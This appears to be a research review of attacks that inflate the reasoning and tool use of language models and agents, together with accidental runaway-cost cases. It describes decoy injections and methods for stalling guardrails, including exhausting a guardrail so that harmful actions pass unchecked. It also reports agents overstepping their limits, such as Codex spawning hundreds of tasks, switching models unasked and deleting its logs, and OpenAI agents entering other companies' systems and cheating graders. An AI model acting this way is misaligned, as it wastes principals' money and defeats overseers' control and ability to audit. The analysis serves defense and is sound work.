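The paper's abstract gives an increase of up to 17-fold for coding agents, but the highest average in its results is 12.7-fold. One blackjack task reached 45-fold, from 215 tokens to 9,693.

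Counting only reasoning tokens understates the attack's effect on Claude Code. The paper calls the effect of its poisoned README and code files negligible because reasoning tokens rose by 1.4 times or less, but output tokens more than doubled in both cases. Agents sometimes wrote extra scripts to solve the decoy instead of working it out in their reasoning, and the developer pays for those tokens too.

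A decoy tuned on one model often works on another, so an attacker who can't query the target can still inflate its reasoning, but can't be sure by how much. Decoys tuned on o1 raised DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than the 10.5-fold increase from decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys tuned on o1-mini raised o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold, compared with 18-fold for decoys tuned on o1 itself.

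Newer models don't appear to resist these attacks better. On FreshQA, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens under attack, about 1.7 times the older o3-mini's 2,180, although the paper says 1.3 times. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that models become more vulnerable as they improve at reasoning. On SQuAD, GPT-5 used 40% fewer reasoning tokens under attack than o3-mini. Without Fable 5's normal token count, its higher total under attack doesn't show that the decoy multiplied its reasoning by more than Claude 3.7's.

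### Detectors, filters and paraphrasing

Three commercial or open-source detectors, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, failed to flag the attack. They look for signs such as forbidden content or strange strings of characters, and a mathematics problem contains neither. Kumar and colleagues then tried two ways of cleaning the outside material before the main model read it: having GPT-4o keep only what was relevant to the question, and having a model paraphrase everything. They tested both on MuSR, where the model normally used 540 reasoning tokens and got 60% of the answers right.

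| Cleaning method | Type of decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Written for the page | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Written for the page | 820 | 40% |

The existing defenses limit compute better than the paper suggests when it calls them largely ineffective. In three of the four combinations of defense and decoy, reasoning was at most 1.5 times its normal level. The exception was filtering a general decoy, where reasoning stayed high and none of the answers addressed the user's question. The filter probably kept the decoy and removed the story, because the planted text presents the decoy as essential.

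The drop in accuracy is the more serious problem, but the test can't show what caused it. It includes no results for filtering or paraphrasing a clean story, so these steps may lower accuracy just as much without an attack. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests the test used very few questions. That might explain why the model scored 40 percentage points higher under attack than without one.

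A cleaner has to decide what the user will need before the main model has worked on the question. A decoy tied to the page's subject makes that decision harder, and the attacker benefits even if the cleaner removes too much. Another approach, which the paper suggests but doesn't test, is to monitor the reasoning for work unrelated to the question. The paper also suggests setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, so that text on a web page can't raise it.

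### Attacks that arrive as the question

In three other attacks, the text that inflates the model's reasoning is part of the prompt. The attacker can be an ordinary customer of the service, and the victim is the provider or another customer.

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that adds a string of tokens to the end of a question. Its method is closest to Engorgio's, but it delays the marker that ends the reasoning stage instead of the end of the text. The search for the string aims to make that marker less likely, make words that tend to accompany extended reasoning more likely, and steer the model towards a long sample of reasoning. It concentrates on selected tokens in the sample because matching more than a thousand of them equally would be too hard. The search requires access to the model's internals. Kumar and colleagues say the attack produces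 up to nine times as many reasoning steps.

The attack in *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs only a normal account. It searches for 20-token prompts that produce long replies, using only the length of each reply as feedback. To keep the search small, it represents each prompt by about 20 numbers, which a fixed formula converts into tokens. It tries a batch of these, keeps the ones that produce the longest replies, and generates the next batch near them. On four of eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, it found a successful prompt within a budget of 10,000 tokens, for between a fraction of a cent and 10 cents.

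But success here meant a reply of 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 18,000 tokens on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The prompts also transferred badly. Those made for one small model mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from other models, except from models trained on the same reasoning examples.

Li and colleagues report that ten or fewer such prompts a minute can cut a service to 1% of its normal throughput, which they measured on private servers rather than a commercial service. One server, running an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards, slowed down badly even when they limited each reply to 256 tokens. Ten such replies a minute is only about 43 tokens a second, so this server had very little capacity. A detector that looked for repeated phrases gave little protection, because the long replies repeated ideas more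 than exact words.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short prompts that read like ordinary puzzles but cause long reasoning. To guide the training, they used a small network that predicts the length of the reasoning from an open model's internal state just after it has read the puzzle. A prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Measuring the target's reasoning after every attempt would have made training slower as the attack improved, since a strong puzzle made their test model reason for more than three minutes. On a model the network wasn't trained on, its predictions correlate only moderately with the true length (0.56), but that was enough to guide training.

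The best version drew an average of 18,759 tokens from ten models, about seven times as many as two sets of ordinary questions. The gap was smaller for hard questions. AIME problems drew 11,926 tokens, and puzzles from a language model with no special training drew 13,904. Training therefore added about 35% to what an attacker could get by asking a model for difficult puzzles. Results ranged from 2,688 tokens for Kimi K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2.

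Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 287, which is the number of tokens generated divided by the number in the prompt. This differs from an amplification factor. A short question with a long answer scores high even if the answer is useful, and AIME problems score 97. Their simulation of a shared server is better evidence of harm. When 10% of requests were attacks and each reply could be up to 32,000 tokens long, the attacks took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. That implies each attack took about 16 times as long to process as a normal request.

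| Attack | Access needed | Reported effect | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | Ability to edit a source, and queries to the target or a similar model | Up to 46× reasoning tokens with a general decoy | A readable decoy in the source, and usually a normal answer |
| Excessive Reasoning Attack | The model's internals | Up to 9× reasoning steps | Meaningless text in the prompt |
| ThinkTrap | An account that shows the length of replies | Replies of 4,096 tokens, the limit in the test | A 20-token prompt and a very long reply |
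| ReasoningBomb | An open model to train on, and an account with the target | 18,759 tokens on average, about 7× ordinary questions | A readable puzzle, with reasoning that suits it |

Providers can easily catch meaningless text because a language model assigns it a very low probability. ReasoningBomb's puzzles are much harder to catch. A set of checks on both prompts and replies flagged 1.6% of them, but also 1.1% of genuine AIME problems. A stricter filter would probably reject real mathematics questions. ThinkTrap's search doesn't require its prompts to make sense, although Liu and colleagues class them as natural enough to avoid detection.

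A puzzle that makes a model reason at length when asked directly may have little effect when hidden in a web page. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1 for comparison with their own attack, reasoning rose only from 920 to 1,100 tokens. They had to give the model a reason to solve their own decoys, which may explain much of the difference between the two attacks.

### When the checker stalls

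In many agents, a second language model, called a *guardrail*, reads the task, the material collected so far and the proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both use such models to approve actions automatically. To judge an action, the guardrail has to read the same untrusted material as the agent, including web pages.

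Ordinary decoys don't work well against guardrails. Six earlier attack methods increased a guardrail's tokens by at most 1.2 times. A guardrail has a narrow task, so it inspects a puzzle on a web page instead of trying to solve it. Zhou and colleagues instead planted text that resembles the guardrail's safety analysis. Guardrails usually work through a list of risks, weigh the evidence on each and then give a verdict. If the planted text looks like a longer version of that list, the guardrail tends to work through it as well. This extra reasoning is still part of the guardrail's assigned task, so a monitor looking for irrelevant reasoning might not flag it.

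The researchers developed the text on one open guardrail model with 8 billion parameters. The same text then increased token use 13- to 63-fold on eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. In the worst cases in tests with complete agents, delay increased 18-fold for an agent operating a desktop, 36-fold for one writing code, 131-fold for one using a web browser and 148-fold for a system of several agents. At 148-fold, a check that normally takes two seconds takes almost five minutes.

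During that time the agent does nothing, because it can't act until the guardrail approves the action. The delay can also recur, because the guardrail reviews the agent's history before each action, and the planted text can slow every check for as long as it stays in that history. If several agents share a guardrail, the others have to wait behind the stalled check even if they never opened the poisoned page.

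A limit on the guardrail's tokens ends the wait but leaves the action without a verdict. The system can then *fail open* and let the action through unchecked, so an attacker could use up the guardrail's tokens to get a harmful action past it. Or the system can *fail closed* and block the action, in which case the planted text has stopped the agent from doing legitimate work. A more capable guardrail model doesn't necessarily help. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models could reason for even longer because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

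## Attacks that keep agents calling tools

An agent can waste tokens up to its model's output limit on every turn, whereas a model that answers in a single generation can do so only once. Text from outsiders also helps determine how many turns the agent takes. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter tool outputs, documents, database records, error messages and intermediate results. An agent reads all of these before choosing its next step, so any of them can prolong a run.

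These attacks use four main routes. A tool's reply can contain a request for another call. A bulky reply can stay in the context, where the principal pays for it again on every later turn. A false error can make the agent retry. An agent can also create work for others by starting sub-agents or sending messages. Most published attacks combine several routes, so their results rarely show the effect of one route alone.

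### Early attacks made agents fail

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents fail at their tasks rather than raise their running costs. Their most effective method added an instruction to the user's request that made the agent keep repeating an action. They tested it on 144 cases in an emulator, where a language model simulated more than 300 tools. The task failure rate rose from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% on GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% on Claude 2. The attack also worked on two agents the researchers built with real tools, one for Gmail and one for data files.

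The study counted failures, not tokens, and each loop ended when the agent reached its maximum number of steps. A user would also notice that the task had failed. The attack worked best when its text was in the user's own request, which limits what an outsider can do. Several later attacks work through the tools instead and let the task finish. *OTora*, for example, describes an attack that inflates an agent's reasoning or tool use while keeping its answer correct.

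### Replies that ask for another call

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker controls a tool server that the agent already uses, and changes only the text the agent reads, leaving the server's function names and final result the same.

Each call must now include a long list of numbers, included only to make the model write more. The server answers the first calls with a notice that another step remains. If the agent abbreviates the list, the server rejects it and requires the agent to repeat the step. After a set number of valid calls, the server returns the genuine result, and the user gets a normal answer.

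The researchers tuned the wording with a search that tries small edits and builds on the ones that work. A handwritten version caused the agent to produce 33,000 to 71,000 output tokens per query, and the search made the attack longer and more reliable. With the model Qwen-3-32B on one set of tasks, the share of runs in which the attack worked and the agent still finished the task rose from 51% to 81%.

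Across six models and two sets of tasks, the full attack raised average output per query from between 87 and 1,298 tokens to between 57,000 and 90,000. The headline figure, a 658-fold increase in cost, is a ratio of output tokens, not money. It comes from Mistral Large, whose output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The ratio is so high because the model's normal answer was so short; its total under attack was the lowest of the twelve combinations of model and task set. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, that increase would raise the cost of a query's output from a third of a cent to $2.29.

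The attack worked and the agent still completed its task in 76 to 96% of runs, while agents normally complete 84 to 100%. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines, because the long runs took up as much as 74% of the memory that the server reserves for unfinished answers.

These results all come from an emulator with fixed tool replies, on tasks that needed only one tool. An agent in that setting has few options other than writing out the list itself.

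### Why a limit on each output misses the chain

The tests had an output limit of 16,384 tokens per generation. The attack stayed within it and still used several times that amount, because the limit applied afresh on every turn. If *M* is the limit on one output and the agent takes *n* turns, the model can write up to

*n* × *M* tokens.

Zhou and colleagues gave a rival attack six tool calls, the same number as their own attack. Six outputs that each reached the token limit would total about 98,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 averaged 81,830 tokens on one set of tasks, or about 13,600 per call if it made six calls.

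Lowering the per-call output limit *M* gives only limited protection. A coding agent sometimes needs thousands of tokens to write a single file, so a strict limit would break useful work. An attacker can also use more calls with shorter outputs. For example, 200 calls of 300 tokens each produce 60,000 tokens without reaching a limit of 1,000 tokens per output. The model would also process its growing history again on every call, which an output limit doesn't count.

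### Poisoned skills in running products

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts nearly the same procedure into a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people extend with skills from other users. The skill presents the numbered steps as a security check that a data provider requires. The researchers ran it in a complete installation with three commercial models, at three settings with progressively longer lists and more steps.

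| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, under attack | Ratio | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4× | $0.02 → $0.08 to $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9× | $0.008 → $0.021 to $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1× | $0.19 → $0.74 to $1.01 |

These ratios are far below 658, partly because the agents could run code. Gemini started writing the numbers out and then switched to a script, while DeepSeek used a script almost from the start. Even the longest run produced only 5,333 output tokens. The baseline was also much larger, because OpenClaw loads its instructions, tool descriptions and the text of every enabled skill into each call, so a normal request already reads tens of thousands of tokens. The emulator result is therefore a poor guide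 to how much the same trick increases token use in a capable agent with a command line.

Scripts didn't remove the extra turns, though, and most of the cost came from rereading the context on each turn. The dollar figures are upper limits because they are calculated at full price for cached tokens, which made up 91% of Gemini's input at the highest setting. They also compare the attack with a typical request, rather than with the same task run without the skill.

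In its most expensive run, Claude filled its context window, compacted its history and still returned no result, at a list price of $1.01. Dong, Lu and colleagues call this a costly failure. In the other runs, the interface determined what the user could notice. A chat window may show every tool call, but a terminal can hide the calls behind short progress messages, and a scheduled job may show nothing while it runs.

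Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SkillBloat*, tested poisoned skills in two coding products, Claude Code and Codex. They took 50 real skills, each with one task, and had a language model rewrite them to include extra reports, checks or retries. They tried 15 kinds of extra work for each skill, then revised the most compute-intensive version five times.

The most expensive version of each skill multiplied total tokens by 5.4 to 10.1 on average, depending on the product and model. The medians were 4.0 to 6.1, and the highest single multiplier was 75.9. On one very simple task, the cost of running Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Agents completed 80 to 92% of tasks under an attack, about as many as without one.

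These figures probably overstate what one poisoned skill would typically do. Each is the highest result from about 20 versions, and Zheng and Chen compared it with the average of three normal runs. Choosing the highest result also favors runs that were long by chance. The tests of Claude Code used Zhipu's GLM models, so they provide little evidence about Claude itself.

### Loops built from ordinary tools

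Simple tools can trap an agent in a loop, without an elaborate server. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 such tools to an agent's normal set. Some have the agent repeat text. Others take it through analysis, validation and refinement, then send it back to the beginning. A third group adds side tasks, such as listing edge cases or researching the history of a problem. Each call is a reasonable response to the previous reply, but together the calls form a loop.

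The researchers first tried this on a simple research agent with 100 normal tools, where token use rose by up to 14.6 times. They then tried it in Qwen-Code, a coding product, with 44 normal tools. The table gives averages over seven programming problems, each run five times.

| Model in Qwen-Code | Normal tokens | With the 14 tools added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× |
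| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× |

Some runs stopped only when they used up the researchers' budget, so the largest ratios partly depend on the size of that budget. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens, 971 times its normal amount, and produced nothing. If nearly all of those were input tokens, they would cost about $980 at GPT-6.2 Astra's full price, or at least $49 with caching.

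The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On graduate-level science questions, the research agent's accuracy barely changed for most models, while token use rose 2.5 to 10.8 times. On coding problems, three of the six models fell below 10% accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that coding needs repeated checks, and the tools can divert the agent at each one. The agent then runs out of budget or spoils a correct solution by revising it.

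They also blocked the model from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin another round of reasoning. Token use still rose as much as 15-fold. Blocking words like these can shorten the text within a step, but the loop increases token use by adding steps.

### Replies that stay on the bill

A tool can also make an agent use more compute by giving it more to read. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies tool replies that contain padding and a plausible reason to make another call. In the basic version, each reply adds 400 to 1,000 tokens. The harness keeps the reply in the context, as it would a useful one.

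The study tested six variants. The first returns the same amount of padding every time, the second keeps changing its format, and the third spreads the loop over several tools. The fourth starts with small replies and enlarges them once the agent is well into the task. The fifth asks the model for long outputs. The sixth adjusts its padding based on whether the agent has kept going, to stay below any limit that might stop the run.

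Across 243 runs on live model services, including normal runs for comparison, the highest reported amplification was 14,293-fold. This figure is a session's total input divided by the input to its first call, so it isn't an amplification factor in the usual sense. Any long session scores high on this measure, and the earlier hundred-turn example, which has no attacker, would score 1,090. The test sessions also began with requests of only 2 to 10 tokens, which raised their scores further.

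At list prices, attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average, about 59 times the 1.4-cent average for normal sessions. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal session. The ratio is rough because the comparison includes only nine normal sessions.

The simple variant with constant padding was the most expensive on average, at $1.43 a session, but its cost depends on the agent continuing to call tools. On Llama 3.3, all nine runs of this variant ended within two turns, and their total input averaged only 23 times that of the first call. The variant that started small averaged 386 times on the same model. An attacker who doesn't know which model the agent uses may therefore do better by starting small.

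Zhang and colleagues also ran the same 12 tasks with old replies kept in full and with them deleted. Keeping them raised the average cost by 22% with one provider and 36% with the other. These increases are small beside a 59-fold difference, which suggests that much of the damage comes from prolonging the run. Rereading old replies matters more as runs get longer. A harness can't simply delete them all, since agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that needed earlier replies when those replies were deleted.

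### False errors that invite retries

Retrying is often the right response to an error, because connections drop and busy servers recover. An attacker can exploit an agent's retries with a tool that always fails.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a database tool with misleading instructions to refresh the session immediately after connecting, supposedly to validate the connection. Refreshing invalidates the connection, so the next operation fails. The agent writes new code, follows the same instructions and fails again, without ever running the user's query. The loop is worse for agents that write and run whole programs, because they regenerate failed code automatically, whereas a person has a chance to intervene between attempts when an agent calls tools one at a time.

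The attacks in *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Clawdrain* also use errors. When the server rejects a malformed list, the agent has to repeat the step without getting closer to the result. The required number of calls is therefore a minimum. A model that kept submitting malformed lists could continue until it stopped or something outside it ended the run. Neither paper measures retries separately from the other steps. SkillBloat included retry loops among its 15 kinds of extra work, but its main results don't separate them either, since they report only the version that used the most resources for each task.

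A tool that never works leaves the user without an answer, so this attack is easier to notice than one that lets the agent answer eventually. Tracing the failure to the tool may still take time, because the log mostly shows an agent writing code that doesn't run.

### Work that spreads between agents

When agents can send each other messages, one input can keep the whole group busy. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang et al.) describes an early form of this attack, in which one compromised agent passes a looping instruction to the agents downstream of it.

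Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORBA*, made the instruction contagious. An agent that follows it processes the same instruction again on its next turn and sends it to every agent it can reach, and those agents do the same. The instruction contains nothing harmful in the usual sense, so a filter for dangerous content has little to detect. The first version of the paper dates from February 2025.

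The researchers tested it on AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, and measured the share of agents that became stuck.

| Framework and model | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| AutoGen, GPT-4 | 77% | 86% | 66% |
| AutoGen, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Camel, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 98% | 92% |
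| Camel, GPT-4 | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| Camel, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 76% | 54% |

In these groups every agent could see shared messages, and even an ordinary injected instruction blocked 29 to 64% of the ten agents. Contagion mattered more when each agent could reach only some of the others, because the ordinary instruction stopped at the first agent's direct neighbors while the contagious one kept spreading. The contagious instruction blocked 92 to 98% of agents arranged around a central one and 67 to 75% of those with random connections, peaking within about four to eight turns.

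The paper reports an average success rate of 85% for the two frameworks, but the results for them in its table average about 78%. It also counts stuck agents rather than tokens, so it doesn't give an amplification factor. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be better at recognizing a pointless chain message.

Sub-agents can multiply work without a contagious message. Suppose a poisoned skill makes an agent split its task among three sub-agents, each of which does the same. After five rounds there are 364 agents. If each one ran the hundred-turn example with caching, the total would be about $3,000, although no single agent would cost more than about $8.40. A limit on each agent doesn't cap the total, just as a limit on each output doesn't.

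Agents can also start work that continues after the conversation ends. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that deployed agents with access to email, Discord and files readily launched background processes with no end condition, even in response to harmless requests. An attacker could trigger the same behavior with a similar request.

### Emulators and running products

The studies differ so much in setting and unit that their largest numbers don't form a ranking.

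| Attack | Where the researchers tested it | What they measured | Largest average result, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking Agents* | Emulator, plus two agents with real tools | Failed tasks | 10.5% → 88.1% in the emulator |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Emulator with fixed tool replies | Output tokens | 658× |
| *Persistent Billable State* | Live model services in a research harness | Cost at list price | $3.40 for one session |
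| *CORBA* | Open-source multi-agent frameworks | Stuck agents | 92% of ten agents |
| *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | Research agent | Total tokens | 14.6× |
| *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | Running product (Qwen-Code) | Total tokens | 142.4× |
| *Clawdrain* | Running product (OpenClaw) | Input tokens | 16.4× (median) |
| *SkillBloat* | Running products (Claude Code, Codex) | Total tokens | 75.9× for one task |

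A real product isn't always safer than an emulator. Clawdrain's ratios were much lower than those in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but the looping tools did more damage in Qwen-Code than in the simpler research agent. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the product's wider range of actions and longer tasks. The two tests also used different problems, so the product may not explain the whole difference.

In all the product tests, the researchers installed the malicious tools themselves, but real agents do have weaknesses that an attacker could use. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, examined 20 open-source agents for failures to control resource use and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of them. These experiments don't show how often anyone exploits such weaknesses.

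### An honest tool with the same pattern

Suppose an honest developer writes a document search tool that returns ten results per page, with excess formatting and a note that more pages remain. An agent looking for one report finds it on the twentieth page. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each page adds 2,000, the agent reads 630,000 tokens over 21 turns, because it rereads the whole context each turn. If the tool returned the report on the first call, the agent would need two turns and read 22,000 tokens, so the bad design multiplies the reading by about 29.

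A hostile tool could produce the same log. One example attack in *Persistent Billable State* is a search tool that reports 200 partial matches and points the agent to the next page. Lee and colleagues deliberately built their looping tools from patterns common in legitimate ones, such as verification and repeated refinement. Dong, Lu and colleagues similarly argue that many real services require several rounds of authentication, so the structure of the attack's numbered steps gives an agent no reason to refuse.

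The badly designed search tool isn't an attack, because nobody meant to waste the agent's compute. It also shows a weakness in the amplification factor, which compares a run under attack with a normal run. For a hostile tool, the normal run uses the original, unaltered version. The badly designed tool wastes compute on every run, including the normal one, so its factor is 1. Detecting the waste requires comparing the tool with a better one for the same task, which an agent in the middle of a run usually doesn't have.

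Intent affects what the operator should do afterwards, which is to remove a hostile server but perhaps only ask an honest developer for better search results. The principal pays the same amount in both cases, so a system that waits for proof of bad intent will let an honest tool waste as much compute as a hostile one.

A more useful test, though not a decisive one, is whether each call brings the task closer to completion. Twenty pages of real search results narrow a search, unlike a list of meaningless numbers, but a hostile tool can invent results that also seem to narrow it. Repeated runs might expose the invented results, because real results end where the data ends, while an adaptive attacker can keep adding pages for as long as the agent requests them. The agent can't make this comparison during a single run because it sees only the next page.

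## Agents that keep working with no attacker present

Agents also waste compute by accident when they repeat a failing step or continue with an impossible task. Bug reports and news stories show that this costs real money, but they rarely show how common it is or exactly what went wrong. Researchers have studied the behavior in controlled experiments, mostly in short runs that cost very little.

### A catalogue of overruns

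*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of overspending from 21 open-source projects, including the agent frameworks LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. Khan searched the projects' public issue trackers for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", looked at 167 candidates and kept 110, dating from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that the software had no working way to limit spending. The rest are 14 requests for such a limit and 5 borderline cases.

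Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the catalogue's 110 entries, from 12 projects. Another 22 entries concern costs that users couldn't see or measure properly. In 13 the context kept growing, and in 11 the problem came from handing work to sub-agents. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a loop in context compaction. Users filed at least ten similar reports about Claude Code between August and December 2025. In another project, a component that monitored an agent's work used as many as 2 million tokens in a single call. One user reported the largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150.

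Two people independently gave each entry one of four labels: a bug the developers had fixed, a bug they hadn't fixed, a maintainer's comment on the wider problem, or a feature request. Khan measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*),

where *A* is the share of entries on which the raters agreed and *C* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. They agreed on 89.4%, and chance would have produced about 35%, so kappa is 0.837. That is strong agreement, but it covers the four labels and not the count of 63. Khan drew up the list of confirmed incidents separately, and it doesn't match the labels, since 82 entries carry one of the two bug labels. When a second rater sorted the entries by mechanism, kappa was only 0.44, so another reader might well count more or fewer than 27 retry loops.

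The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how often they happen. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about overruns, and nobody knows how many runs finished without trouble. The catalogue leaves out closed products such as Cursor, and a company that loses a large sum probably doesn't describe it in a public bug report. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people building agents also grew.

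To check whether the choice of projects had produced the result, Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects selected without regard to cost complaints. Twelve had at least one qualifying report. This makes it unlikely that overruns are limited to a few careless projects, although only one person did the sorting. The count doesn't show what share of deployments overspend.

Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two of a report. Khan, who also built software that enforces a budget, found no case where anyone caught an overrun before a user paid for it. The method almost guarantees that result, because people would rarely report an overrun that cost nobody anything.

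### Three runaway agents

The best-known accidental overrun involves an accounting agent at an unnamed financial-services company. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the incident from press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The agent was reconciling anomalies in a ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. The agent also had write access to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

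These figures work out to about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. At GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price, $3.30 buys about 400,000 tokens. A single loop that waits for a model to read that much text and reply couldn't run that fast, so probably either the agent was making many attempts in parallel or much of the money went to other paid services. In either case, the trigger was an ordinary data error that retrying could not fix.

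In the second case, according to Cross (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, a user asked OpenAI's Codex on July 10, 2026 to check the user interface of one part of a product. The agent, running in a test version of the software, started 826 child tasks and switched to a more capable model without asking. It then worked on servers, login systems, audits and release preparation. The user had set no spending limit or alert.

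The $78,000 is an estimate, apparently the user's own, and not an invoice. One group of 104 child tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, reading that many would cost about $59,000 from the cache and $1.2 million at full price, so any estimate depends heavily on how much of the text was cached. The user's estimate averages $94 for each of the 826 tasks, which might not have attracted attention in any one of them. The agent deleted most of its logs, which makes it nearly impossible to find out why it started so many tasks.

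A third user publicly corrected an estimate of this kind. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user described a Codex session with 25,000 calls, 76 restarts and no results. The user first reported about 9.31 billion "billed tokens" over a wider period, then explained that 97.9% of them were cached text that the software had resent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, 9.31 billion new input tokens would cost about $74,000, but reading 97.9% of them from the cache lowers the cost to about $5,200. The tokens were still wasted, because the software sent the same large contexts over thousands of turns without producing anything.

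Operators can also learn about the spending too late to stop it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud logs a call to a model within minutes but doesn't show the cost in its billing data until about a day later. An alert based on spending would therefore have arrived long after the accounting agent's hour was over.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks when some of the agents went far beyond what the tests allowed, including by entering other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four behavior patterns that contributed. The agents rarely gave up, and those mainly responsible used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

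The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Some of this difference is expected, because an agent stops when it solves its task, while one that can't solve it has more time to look for help. But this is also the problem OpenAI describes, since an agent with an unsolvable task had no accepted way to finish.

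A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. The people who built the test suspected only a few of the tasks were impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The models also came to suspect that some tasks were impossible, but they didn't stop, and the suspicion appears to have encouraged them to cheat.

Some agents also kept working because they misunderstood how they would be graded. They had obtained the correct answer days earlier by cheating, but had concluded from public documents that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader OpenAI was using did not check this, so the extra work did not improve their scores. OpenAI now says that an agent with a broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop safely, and it is expanding the use of graders that reward this.

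### Tasks with a necessary tool removed

An *infeasible task* is one that an agent can't complete with the information, tools and permissions it has. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such tasks in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* They started with tasks that three strong models could all solve, then removed the tools that the models used in every successful run. If every successful run used the payment tool, for instance, the task probably can't be done without it.

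This produced 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. The other 5.3% still had a usable substitute, so about five percentage points of any model's error rate could come from tasks it was right to attempt.

The researchers told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. They measured the *false-continue rate*, the share of infeasible tasks on which the model went ahead anyway. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Rates were generally highest on long customer-service tasks, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead on 99.1% of the infeasible ones. Models might do worse in ordinary use, where nobody tells them they can stop.

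Models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they went ahead as when they stopped. GPT-5.5 averaged 6,000 tokens when it went ahead and 1,300 when it stopped. The tasks differed, and models may be more likely to stop on simple ones, so the ratio isn't exactly what stopping would have saved. These token counts are also tiny compared with the accounting agent's bill.

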